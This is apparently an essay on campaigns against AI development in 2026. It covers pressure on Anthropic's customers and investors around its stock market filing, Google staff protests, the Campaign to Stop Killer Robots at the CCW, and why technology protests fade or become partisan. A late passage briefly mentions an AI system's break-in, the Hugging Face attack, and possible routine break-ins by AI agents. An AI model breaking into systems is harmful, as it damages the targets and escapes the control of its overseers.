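Campaigners might press Anthropic's largest customers, a smaller and richer group than its individual users. Five customers provided 25 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to newmoney's article on the company's stock market filing, *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Losing one of them would affect Anthropic far more than thousands of people deleting an app.

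Persuading such a customer would be harder than persuading a supermarket to drop GM soya, because Anthropic's customers want more of what they buy. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports a net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

The Pentagon had already tried similar pressure, with far more power than any campaign has. Its label threatened to stop companies that worked with the US government from working with Anthropic. Anthropic still refused the Pentagon's terms, and its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of the year, to $11.56 billion. The company was defending a principle it had built its reputation on, so it might give way more easily on something else. But the episode suggests that even a very powerful customer cannot always sway an AI company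 whose products are in high demand.

The suppliers have little reason to help campaigners. Anthropic's contracts for computing power with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others total roughly $637 billion. A supplier that refused to serve the company on principle would give up its share of that money.

Some customers would like to use less AI but find it hard to refuse. In November 2026, more than 540 Google employees signed a union petition asking the company to stop cutting off its search engine for schools that turn off its AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Google staff push back on cutting off Search for schools*). A school can't easily boycott one product if it loses another that its pupils rely on. Asking Google to separate the two would be a modest, specific demand that parents could support without having an opinion about superintelligence.

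### What staff have won

AI workers' best-known success also happened at Google. In March 2018 news broke that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify people and objects in drone video. About 3,000 employees signed a protest letter. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

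The victory did not last. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025. In 2026, Alex Turner and more than 250 colleagues objected to a new Pentagon contract, but Google signed it. The second protest was much smaller, which may be enough to explain why it failed. Google also had more to lose by refusing, because OpenAI had shown in February how quickly a rival would take a contract another company had turned down.

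Staff have the most power when they ask for something specific, as they did over Maven. A thousand employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", but they addressed it to the US government and did not threaten to stop work. If the same people refused to train a particular model, they would put much more pressure on their employers.

### What a stock market listing changes

Berk and van Binsbergen would rather see concerned investors buy shares and vote than sell them. In a well-known example from 2021, Engine No. 1, a small investment fund that owned about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil, persuaded larger shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board. The fund thought the company was unprepared for a move away from oil. But ExxonMobil later bought a large American oil producer and increased its output, so winning seats did not change its main business.

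At Anthropic, shareholders could not win a comparable vote without the founders' consent. The company's seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters through a single special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so they could defeat a pause even if every ordinary shareholder voted for it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Anthropic designed the trust to stop the company from pursuing only profit, and its trustees may resist investors who want faster development, but they could resist campaigners just as easily. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and says the founders and employees together can overrule it.

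Investors might have more influence by refusing to supply new money than by selling shares they already own. When a university sells existing shares, the company loses nothing, but new shares bring in cash that the company can spend. This matters more for AI than for oil, because an oil company can usually pay for new wells out of its profits. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. However, a refusal to invest works only if others refuse too. Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and the press expected it to be valued at more than $2 trillion when it went public. Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that withholding money can stop a profitable project, because someone else will fund it.

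A stock market listing gives campaigners new material. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the risks to its business, and investors can sue if the description misleads them. In its filing, Anthropic warns of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions these risks only briefly and plays them down, but a student who wants a university to sell its Anthropic shares can still quote the company's own warning. The sale would hardly affect Anthropic's finances, but the argument on campus might influence where computer science students choose to work.

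OpenAI may face the same kind of campaign. QuitGPT renewed its call for a boycott after reports that the company had confidentially filed to go public, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. The campaign took some inspiration from Scott Galloway, a marketing professor who argued that a fall in subscriptions could alarm the stock market. If it went public, OpenAI would have to publish its revenue every quarter, so campaigners would find out whether they had noticeably reduced it.

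### Harrison's forecast

Harrison thought in 2023 that campaigns against AI companies were unlikely to stop AI development, because the companies were not building their models for short-term profit, people used AI in too many ways for a boycott to be practical, and many of the best models were free. But he thought public pressure could change how companies behaved, and gave Project Maven as an example.

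His conclusion has held up better than his first reason. OpenAI was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year when he wrote, so a few lost customers hardly mattered. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. A profitable company has more to lose from a boycott, and one with shareholders will have to explain any loss of customers to them. But the profit comes from demand that has grown far faster than any boycott, much of it from businesses that have shown no wish to leave.

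The events of 2026 fit his distinction between stopping AI and changing what companies do with it. OpenAI promised to change the wording of a contract, but it kept the contract and did not stop training models. Anthropic's filing shows why a larger campaign against one company might fail in the same way. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company says it will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. Campaigners could reasonably press Anthropic to lobby for a law that would bind those rivals too. They would still have to persuade a government, but they would have a rich company's support if Anthropic was sincere.

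## The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

A US law that slowed Anthropic and its American rivals would not bind companies in other countries. That would take a treaty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition, has sought a treaty on one military use of AI since 2012. It wants to ban or restrict weapons that select and attack targets without human control, and it began before armies were using them widely. More than 160 governments now support negotiations, but in November 2026 a conference in Geneva postponed the question of binding rules for another two years.

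Once a person has switched on an autonomous weapon, it finds its own target by comparing what its sensors detect with a stored description. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone whose pilot chooses each target is not autonomous. Some autonomous weapons use no AI. A landmine is a crude example, because its victim sets it off.

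### Veterans of the landmine treaty

Seven organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012, according to its launch statement (Stop Killer Robots, 2013). About 65 campaigners from 30 organisations came to London for the public launch in April 2013, and a talking "friendly" robot performed in Parliament Square (Stop Killer Robots, *Campaign launch in London*). Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch (2013) said that killer robots "should never be built". By 2024 the coalition had more than 250 member organisations in 70 countries.

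Many of the founders had helped to ban weapons before. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the coalition until 2021, chaired the campaign behind the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee*. In the mid-1990s, governments failed to agree on a landmine ban under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Canada therefore invited willing countries to negotiate elsewhere, and 122 of them signed a ban in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway later did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that may lie unexploded for years, and a treaty followed in 2008.

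The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The bans still achieved a good deal, because members destroyed their stocks and even countries that had not joined found the weapons embarrassing to use. The American military used almost no anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. But this restraint weakened when countries felt threatened. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty.

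### The ban on blinding lasers

For campaigners who want to act before the harm occurs, the ban on blinding lasers is a closer precedent than the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which had already maimed thousands of people. Stop Killer Robots (2014) recounts that Sweden and Switzerland called for a ban on blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and that the Red Cross held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch identified ten American blinding-laser programmes, many of them previously unknown to the public. One weapon that was close to production could burn out retinas from up to 3,000 feet away, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. That September the Pentagon changed its policy and supported a ban, and on 13 October the CCW's members adopted one in Vienna.

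Governments banned blinding laser weapons before they were common. The Red Cross said this was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that governments had outlawed a militarily useful weapon before its use in battle (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). That slightly overstates the achievement, because American intelligence later concluded that Iraq had used some lasers to injure Iranian soldiers in the 1980s, and counted more than 4,000 eye casualties.

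Governments were able to act partly because the ban was narrow and covered a weapon they could easily do without. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blinded someone by accident. The main prohibition does not mention manufacture or storage.

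Human Rights Watch argues in a paper that killer robots raise the same concerns as blinding lasers did, including danger to civilians and the risk that the weapons will spread, though it accepts that the two differ in many ways. Probably the most important difference is that a blinding laser is one kind of device, whereas autonomy is a capability that engineers can add to almost any weapon, sometimes by changing only the software. Armies also want autonomy much more than they wanted blinding lasers. In Ukraine, for example, each side jams the radio link between the other's drones and their pilots, and autonomy lets a drone finish its attack without that link.

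### What counts as human control

The campaign's central demand is "meaningful human control" over decisions to kill, a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Campaigners could use it without first settling how much autonomy was too much, and few governments wanted to say they opposed it. But governments can endorse the phrase and still disagree about what it requires.

Warships have long carried guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because people react too slowly. An officer watches and can switch the gun off. Most people would accept that as human control, but they might not say the same of a drone that flies to an area and attacks any tank it recognises. Systems that suggest targets are harder to judge, because a person approves each strike. Israel and the United States used such systems in tens of thousands of strikes on Gaza and Iran, according to Antena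 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report. Some Israeli officers told journalists in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds checking a target, though the army disputes this account. A treaty that only required human approval would allow such brief checks. Campaigners added the word "meaningful" to "human control" to exclude them, but governments would have to agree on how much time and information an officer needs.

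In 2013 the campaign wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons outright. It now proposes to prohibit only those that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Navies could therefore keep their missile defences. The change is sensible because few governments would scrap equipment that protects their own sailors.

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, its first report calling for a ban, and two days later the Pentagon issued the first policy by any country on fully autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *First year of campaigning* reports the two events together, but no large bureaucracy writes a policy in two days, so the report can't have caused it. *First year of campaigning* adds that some people read the policy as requiring a human decision whenever a weapon uses lethal force. The policy actually calls for "appropriate levels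 of human judgment", a looser standard that lets the Pentagon decide what is appropriate.

### *Slaughterbots*

The campaign's name brought publicity to a subject that diplomats call "lethal autonomous weapons systems". But it also suggests humanoid soldiers from the distant future, whereas the real weapons are mostly drones and missiles. A government that buys drones that choose their own targets can therefore honestly deny having killer robots.

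In November 2017 the campaign screened *Slaughterbots*, a short film, during the CCW talks in Geneva. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that later organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, had made it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the film, an executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder senators and students. Russell appears at the end and says that the film shows what can happen when people combine existing technologies.

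Millions of people watched *Slaughterbots* online. Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy, thought the film was misleading. He argued that governments were unlikely to mass-produce such drones for killing crowds, that defences against them existed, and that terrorists would struggle to obtain the drones in large numbers. Russell and his colleagues replied that a treaty would stop arms manufacturers from producing the drones in bulk, leaving few for terrorists to buy.

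The war in Ukraine has since supported parts of both arguments. Russia and Ukraine build millions of small explosive drones, and Russian operators have used them to hunt civilians in the city of Kherson. But people steer most of these drones, and nets and jamming stop many of them. Many are also cheap quadcopters made from commercial parts, so a treaty that binds arms manufacturers would not keep them from a determined murderer.

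The film made an abstract danger easy to picture, but it also let critics debate whether one gadget was realistic instead of whether machines should choose whom to kill. AI campaigners who describe in detail how a superintelligence might kill everyone take the same risk, because an opponent can refute one step of the story and dismiss the whole warning.

### One objection is enough

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since May 2014. The convention has 128 member countries, which decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal that the other 127 support. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using this rule to prevent negotiations on a binding treaty.

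Treaty supporters therefore turned to the UN General Assembly, where all 193 members can vote and none has a veto. Austria proposed the first resolution on the subject in 2023. The Assembly voted as follows in the first three years.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Countries against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
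| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The United States voted for the 2023 resolution (Arab News Japan, *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2023), but under President Trump it joined the opponents in 2025. China abstained in all three votes.

These majorities are less impressive than they look because the resolutions asked for little. The first requested a report from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. The second set up informal talks in New York, after the United States and a few other countries opposed a mandate to negotiate. The third, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), asked the CCW's members to finish preparatory work "with a view to future negotiations". The majority had gone to the Assembly to escape the CCW's consensus rule, but this resolution sent the work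 back to the CCW.

In October 2026 an Assembly committee went further and approved a resolution calling for negotiations. It won 163 votes, and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea opposed it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). In September the CCW's members had agreed on a text defining the weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Both came shortly before the convention's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

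### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, describes the week's drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Most governments supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening all its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon delegates were considering a "framework protocol", but hardly anyone seemed to know what that was.

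Overnight, supporters of a treaty kept weakening the text in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States. The protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference agreed to this version shortly before five.

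A group of government experts now has two years to write the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross said governments had missed an opportunity. The new mandate is some progress on paper, because it covers the instrument itself, while the 2023 mandate quoted by Human Rights Watch covered only "a set of elements of an instrument". But any member can still block the result in 2028.

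Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats quoted by Antena 3 said Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. The consensus rule makes it hard to tell how much this difference matters, because once Russia had refused to negotiate, no other country had to reveal whether it would have refused too. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which all develop AI weapons, reportedly also preferred a non-binding agreement, while China and Iran said they were open to a new protocol. Some of those positions might have changed if a treaty had been about to pass.

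### What the campaign has to show for 14 years

The campaign helped put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda when they hardly existed. The UN's own investigator on unlawful killings also called for a moratorium in 2013, but governments would probably have paid less attention without an organised coalition attending every meeting. The campaign kept most of them interested for more than a decade.

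The campaign has not limited anyone's weapons. It is uncertain how far autonomous weapons have spread. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet in wide use, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a person or a machine chose a target. A ban could still come before the weapons are common, as it did with blinding lasers, but the war in Ukraine has made armies keener to have autonomous weapons.

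Some campaigners now want to leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, as Canada did over landmines. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, previously led a campaign of this kind for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which governments negotiated in 2017 on a mandate from the General Assembly. By October 2025 the treaty had 74 member countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia or Israel would not directly limit the armies most likely to use them, but it might still discourage other countries from buying the weapons and could make them less respectable.

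### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute that set off the ChatGPT boycott in February 2026 was partly about fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, which could include such weapons because no treaty or American law bans them. The ban that the campaign had failed to win would have settled that part of the dispute.

Anthropic's objection was also weaker than the campaign's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's AI was not reliable enough to control such weapons, but accepted that they might one day be needed for national defence. More reliable AI might therefore satisfy Anthropic, but many in the campaign think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill someone however accurate it is.

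OpenAI, which took a Pentagon contract after Anthropic's refusal, said its terms barred its AI from directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. That limit depends on rules the government can change, and Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate" human judgement. Anthropic showed that a company can refuse, but the Pentagon found another supplier, and only a law or treaty would bind all suppliers.

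### A treaty on superintelligence

Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence would find the landmine model even less useful. Each country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer, whatever the others do. If 160 countries renounced superintelligence and the United States and China did not, people in the 160 would be in nearly as much danger as before. A treaty would have to start with the countries that could build superintelligence, as the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests started with countries that had nuclear weapons, and add the rest later. A large majority in the General Assembly could put pressure on the United States and China, but the votes on autonomous weapons suggest both countries can resist it for years.

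The two governments might have a stronger motive in this case, because a superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten the country that built it, whereas a working autonomous weapon gives its owner an advantage. But leaders will have this motive only if they believe they could not control a superintelligence. Those who think they could will see it as the most valuable weapon ever made, and will be even less willing to give it up than autonomous drones. During the Geneva conference, American diplomats said that Trump and President Xi Jinping of China had just discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, Antena 3 reports. The United States still would not commit to a binding treaty, so talks between the two leaders are possible but may produce no more than a statement.

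Drafters would also need to define what they were banning. The CCW's members took 12 years to agree on a text defining autonomous weapons, some of which already existed. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and a phrase like "safe and under democratic control" could cause the same arguments as "meaningful human control". A treaty could instead limit something inspectors can measure. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, caps the computing power used in training. But the cap would have to fall as developers learned to train more capable systems with less computing power, and under the consensus rule any one country could block each reduction.

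## Why technology protests fade or turn partisan

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has lasted 14 years partly because it never needed crowds. Its lawyers and researchers could keep going to Geneva even when the public at home wasn't paying attention. Mass movements seldom last that long. The nuclear freeze campaign, for example, was shrinking less than three years after it filled Central Park. Other movements keep the public's attention but become identified with one political party, which can be nearly as damaging.

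### Downs's cycle

The best-known account of fading attention is *Up and down with ecology* (1972), by the American economist Anthony Downs. Downs argued that a domestic problem "suddenly leaps into prominence", stays there briefly and then fades while still largely unsolved. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

Pundit's *Up and Down with COVID-19*, written by two policy scholars in late 2020, illustrates the stages with the pandemic. In the *pre-problem stage*, experts know about a danger but the public ignores it. One New Zealand epidemiologist said he had been "preaching to empty halls" for years. A striking event then brings *alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm*, when people demand action and expect it to work, as New Zealanders did during their first lockdown. The third stage is *realising the cost of significant progress*. Large groups discover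 that they will have to make sacrifices and start to object, as businesses did to closed borders. Then comes a *gradual decline of intense public interest*. Some people are discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid the subject, others are bored, and a newer issue takes over. In the *post-problem stage*, interest returns only in short bursts, but the agencies and programmes governments set up earlier keep working.

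Downs expected only problems that meet three conditions to follow this course, as Simonpoli (2023) explains in a guide for students. First, most people suffer much less from the problem than some minority does, so their own lives do not keep reminding them of it. Second, the arrangements that cause the problem benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not dramatic enough to hold the attention of people who follow the news partly for entertainment.

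Covid did not meet the first condition, since lockdowns affected nearly everyone, yet it still dropped off the political agenda. (Vaccines had made it less dangerous by then, so it is not a clean counterexample.)

### Nuclear war and the environment in the polls

Since the 1930s, Gallup has asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Its interviewers offer no list of answers, which makes the question a good measure of salience. In December 1983, 24 per cent named nuclear war. According to The Nation, that made it the top answer, at nearly four times its July figure. The interviews began days after ABC broadcast the film *The Day After*. But the share of people who thought a nuclear war was close had been falling since 1982, according to Powell's master's thesis. The film apparently made people think about nuclear war more often without convincing them that it was more likely.

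By January 1986 only 11 per cent named nuclear war and the arms race, according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). When the fall happened is less clear. In the spring of 1985, 23 per cent had named "fear of war and international unrest", a broader category (Los Angeles Times, 1985). A different survey in early 1985 found that 26 per cent thought nuclear war was the country's chief concern, up from 17 per cent in 1982 (Los Angeles Times, *Public Expects Healthier Economy*). If these surveys are right, the freeze campaign began to shrink while the public was still worried, so boredom cannot be the main reason.

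Environmental concern fits the cycle even less well, because it keeps coming back. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote that she had watched media coverage of the subject go through the cycle twice, from alarmed headlines to stories about a movement in disarray. She thought the excitement after the first Earth Day in 1970 had lasted almost a decade. In Britain, more people named the environment as a leading issue during the protests of 2019. The pandemic pushed it down the list, it rose again around the UN climate conference in Glasgow in 2021, and then the cost of living displaced it.

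People can also stop naming a problem as the biggest without changing their minds about it. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, reviewed a decade of polls and found that few people still named pollution as the biggest problem, though support for environmental protection had held up. The same gap exists now. Pew Research Center's *Money in politics, health care affordability rank as top national problems* (2026) reports that 39 per cent of Americans considered climate change a very big problem in April 2026. That month, 1 per cent named the environment when Gallup asked about the biggest problem. Downs's cycle describes which problems people name as the biggest much better than it describes how serious they think each problem is.

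### Concessions, defeats and other crises

David Meyer, a sociologist who studied the nuclear freeze movement, thinks that a movement declines when institutions appear able to manage the problem, whether or not they have solved it. Huge protests then seem less urgent, and a slogan simple enough for a placard no longer fits the situation, so a government that responds to protesters makes it harder for them to go on protesting. Meyer thinks that explanations based on fatigue or an inevitable cycle miss this interaction between movements and governments.

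The dates fit his explanation fairly well. Arms talks between Washington and Moscow resumed in early 1985, and Reagan met Gorbachev that November, two months before Gallup's figure of 11 per cent. The 1963 test ban likewise weakened the campaign against fallout. Fatigue does not easily explain why protest revived so quickly when the nuclear powers resumed testing in 1961.

But Walter Mondale's defeat in the 1984 election had also given politicians less reason to listen to the freeze campaign. The defeat and the new talks came only months apart, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the campaign's decline.

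Other movements have declined for different reasons. Loyalty investigations frightened many of the atomic scientists into silence, and long prison sentences made it riskier to join Just Stop Oil. Activists also burn out, particularly in groups like Extinction Rebellion that ask members to risk arrest. A rival crisis can draw away a movement's audience or its activists, as the Vietnam war did to the American campaign against nuclear weapons in the mid-1960s. Hilgartner et al. argue that newspapers, parliaments and other public arenas have a limited "carrying capacity", so problems compete for attention and need fresh drama to keep it. On this view, even a well-run campaign can lose public attention to a war or a recession.

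An alarming film does not guarantee attention either. In August 2023, while *Oppenheimer* was in cinemas, activists marched to a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Meyer could make out no more than a couple of dozen people in their photographs, even though the world had about 12,000 nuclear weapons at the time. Americans had seen *The Day After*, by contrast, during an open dispute among experts, which is when Meyer expects movements to grow.

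### What remains after the crowds leave

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea on the American government. It counted 2,071 times that the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982, and sorted them by subject. Almost every subject had a decade in which this activity clearly peaked. In defence, foreign affairs, welfare, education and transport, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak than before it, which supports Downs's claim that a problem never quite returns to obscurity. The measure is rough because a government can reorganise an agency without changing what the agency does.

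Their comparison with Gallup's question shows that government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of 12 subjects, and in the following decade in four, including the environment. Two-thirds of the changes to environmental organisations came after 1970, when the public had begun to name other problems. A movement that is losing its crowds may therefore be entering the period when officials decide what to build.

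Once an agency exists, campaigners no longer have to prove that the problem is the government's business. The agency has staff and a budget, and people who depend on it will defend it. But Peters and Hogwood found that agencies were often replaced after a peak, and the new agency can have different priorities. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security.

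Private organisations and experienced people last too. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* outlived the lobbying campaign of 1945, and Frieda Lurken took what she had learned in Extinction Rebellion to Pull the Plug. Meyer advises organisers to keep going through the quiet years, to try far more often than they expect to succeed, and to claim modest gains as victories. PauseAI would find the last hard, because by its own argument a modest gain that leaves companies free to build superintelligence is hardly a gain.

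### How an issue comes to belong to one party

The nuclear freeze had won over many Reagan voters in 1980. Once every major Democratic candidate had endorsed it, supporting it became a way of opposing the president, and The Nation says this left a once bipartisan issue heavily polarised. This can happen even when the issue itself hasn't changed. One party sees an advantage in adopting it, the other finds that attacking it pleases its own voters, and people who haven't thought much about it take their party's side.

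American environmentalism took longer to divide the parties. Richard Nixon, a Republican, created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and in 1990 George H. W. Bush signed a major clean air law that both parties supported. The researcher Jeffrey Heninger, who studied this history for its lessons about AI, argues that the later split was not inevitable. In many other countries, the parties are much closer on environmental issues. In the United States, environmental groups drew closer to the Democrats while fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks worked with the Republicans.

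Partisanship can sometimes help a movement. Germany's Greens kept opposition to nuclear power alive for decades between accidents, and negotiated plant closures when they entered government. They could do this because a small share of the vote was enough to win seats, which they could use to bargain their way into a coalition. An American movement that joins one of the two big parties has to wait for that party to win, and its gains are at risk when the party loses.

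An AI treaty would be even harder to get through the Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote. That means 67 votes if every senator takes part, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Hardly anyone yet names AI as America's biggest problem. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* puts "advancement of computers/technology" at 1 per cent in September 2026, level with the environment. In July the figure rounded to zero (Gallup, 2026), which means no more than about six people in a sample of 1,200. The true level of concern may be higher, because someone who fears losing a job to AI might answer "unemployment". The September interviews also began a week before Jacob Coxon's warning. Even so, AI is far below the 24 per cent that nuclear war once reached.

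Political organisers are betting that this will change. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $6.5 million in the November midterms on candidates who wanted more AI regulation. It then announced $1.1 million of research into how to talk to voters about AI (Riccardi, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*). Its co-founder Rob Flaherty said that voters had not known which party to trust on AI at the start of the campaign, and that President Trump's opposition to regulation had since given Democrats the lead.

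The Democrats' sweeping victories do not show that AI won them votes. In a September Gallup poll, 31 per cent of Americans named an economic problem and 30 per cent named the government or poor leadership. The data analyst David Shor told a Democratic conference that AI was a rare issue on which voters of both parties embrace regulation. If he is right, his party has a good reason to campaign on it, but that should worry AI campaigners. Some Republicans, notably Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, have distanced themselves from Trump's position, and they will find that harder once regulation sounds like a Democratic policy.

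Humans First shows how hard it already is to organise on the right. The group began as a bipartisan project but now calls itself a conservative movement, and its public face is the right-wing activist Amy Kremer. Townhall (2026), a conservative website, calls the group's claim to be conservative a lie. It cites a Fox News finding that the first employees listed in the group's incorporation records worked for the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, and an NBC News report that the Center also lent the group start-up money. A branch of the Green Party helped organise one of its protests against data centres on 18 July. Fox News also reported that footage from five of the protests showed few people.

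Reporters can fairly ask who paid for a movement that calls itself grass-roots, but the group's origins don't prove that Kremer or her supporters are insincere. A Green who attends a conservative protest could equally be evidence that the issue crosses party lines. Townhall also quotes the Innovation Council, which promotes Trump's AI plan and had its own reasons to publicise empty protests, but the low turnout is harder to dismiss.

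### Does a broad movement lose its aim?

One of Anton Leicht's objections to a broad AI movement is that it would drift from its founders' aim, because most people who joined would care about something else. Humans First looks like an example. Staff from an organisation concerned with catastrophic risk helped to start it, and by July it was protesting against data centres. The October walkouts, whose demands varied from city to city, are another example.

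*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, says that climate advocates spent too long treating everyday concerns as less important than the global danger, when those concerns were what got people to care. It cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 per cent of people worried about job losses and only 27 per cent about AI systems going rogue, the least common worry. At a UN meeting on AI, the loudest applause went to a call to action about children.

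Leicht is probably right that campaigners lose control of a movement as it grows. His advice is less convincing, because people are already organising over jobs, children and data centres, and will continue even if those who fear superintelligence stay away. The freeze campaign kept to one demand, but its activists had agreed on it before the crowds arrived. AI campaigners have several organisations, which have not agreed on a single demand.

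### Whether incidents could hold attention

AI meets only some of Downs's conditions for public interest to fade. Few people have suffered from an AI system's break-in, and powerful companies profit from the technology. But widespread job losses would give a large part of the public a daily reminder of the problem, and AI has plenty of drama. There are also obvious people to blame, and Simonpoli notes that outrage is easier to keep up when it can fall on a small group, such as the fossil fuel industry, than when everyone would have to change.

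Peters and Hogwood add that wars do not pass through the cycle as pollution does, because events keep forcing the public to pay attention to them, even when it is bored. A run of serious AI incidents might keep attention on AI in the same way, but the Hugging Face attack alone did not. According to the climate campaigner's essay, the shock gave way to arguments that the attack had been a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off, and then news coverage turned to other subjects. The essay uses the writer Roman Krznaric's theory that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready ideas all at once. By that standard, AI campaigners have had something like a crisis and have plenty of ideas, but their movement is still small.

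Repeated incidents could also make people indifferent. Human hackers already break into companies so often that most cases get little notice, and break-ins by AI agents could become just as routine. Visible progress in AI can also help or hurt campaigners, because each new model gives them something to warn about but gives most users a better product.

Gallup's 1 per cent figure for AI could rise quickly, as its figure for nuclear war did between July and December 1983. But the Senate had already rejected the nuclear freeze before the nuclear war figure peaked.

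## How AI differs, beginning with its popularity

One possible reason so few voters name AI as a top problem is that many find it useful. Europeans could reject GM soya without missing anything, and people had no personal use for nuclear missiles. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users, so a campaign against AI has to persuade people to oppose something they may use regularly.

### What users think

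*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, and roughly a quarter used them every day. Three in ten said chatbots helped them be productive, and only 5 per cent said the opposite. Yet four in ten expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, while far fewer expected it to do good.

An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found a similar split. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57 per cent of Americans called AI bad for society, but half said it was good for them personally.

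Wider use has not made people less worried. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, to 52 per cent the following summer. It was still 52 per cent in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026), although the share using ChatGPT had more than doubled in between.

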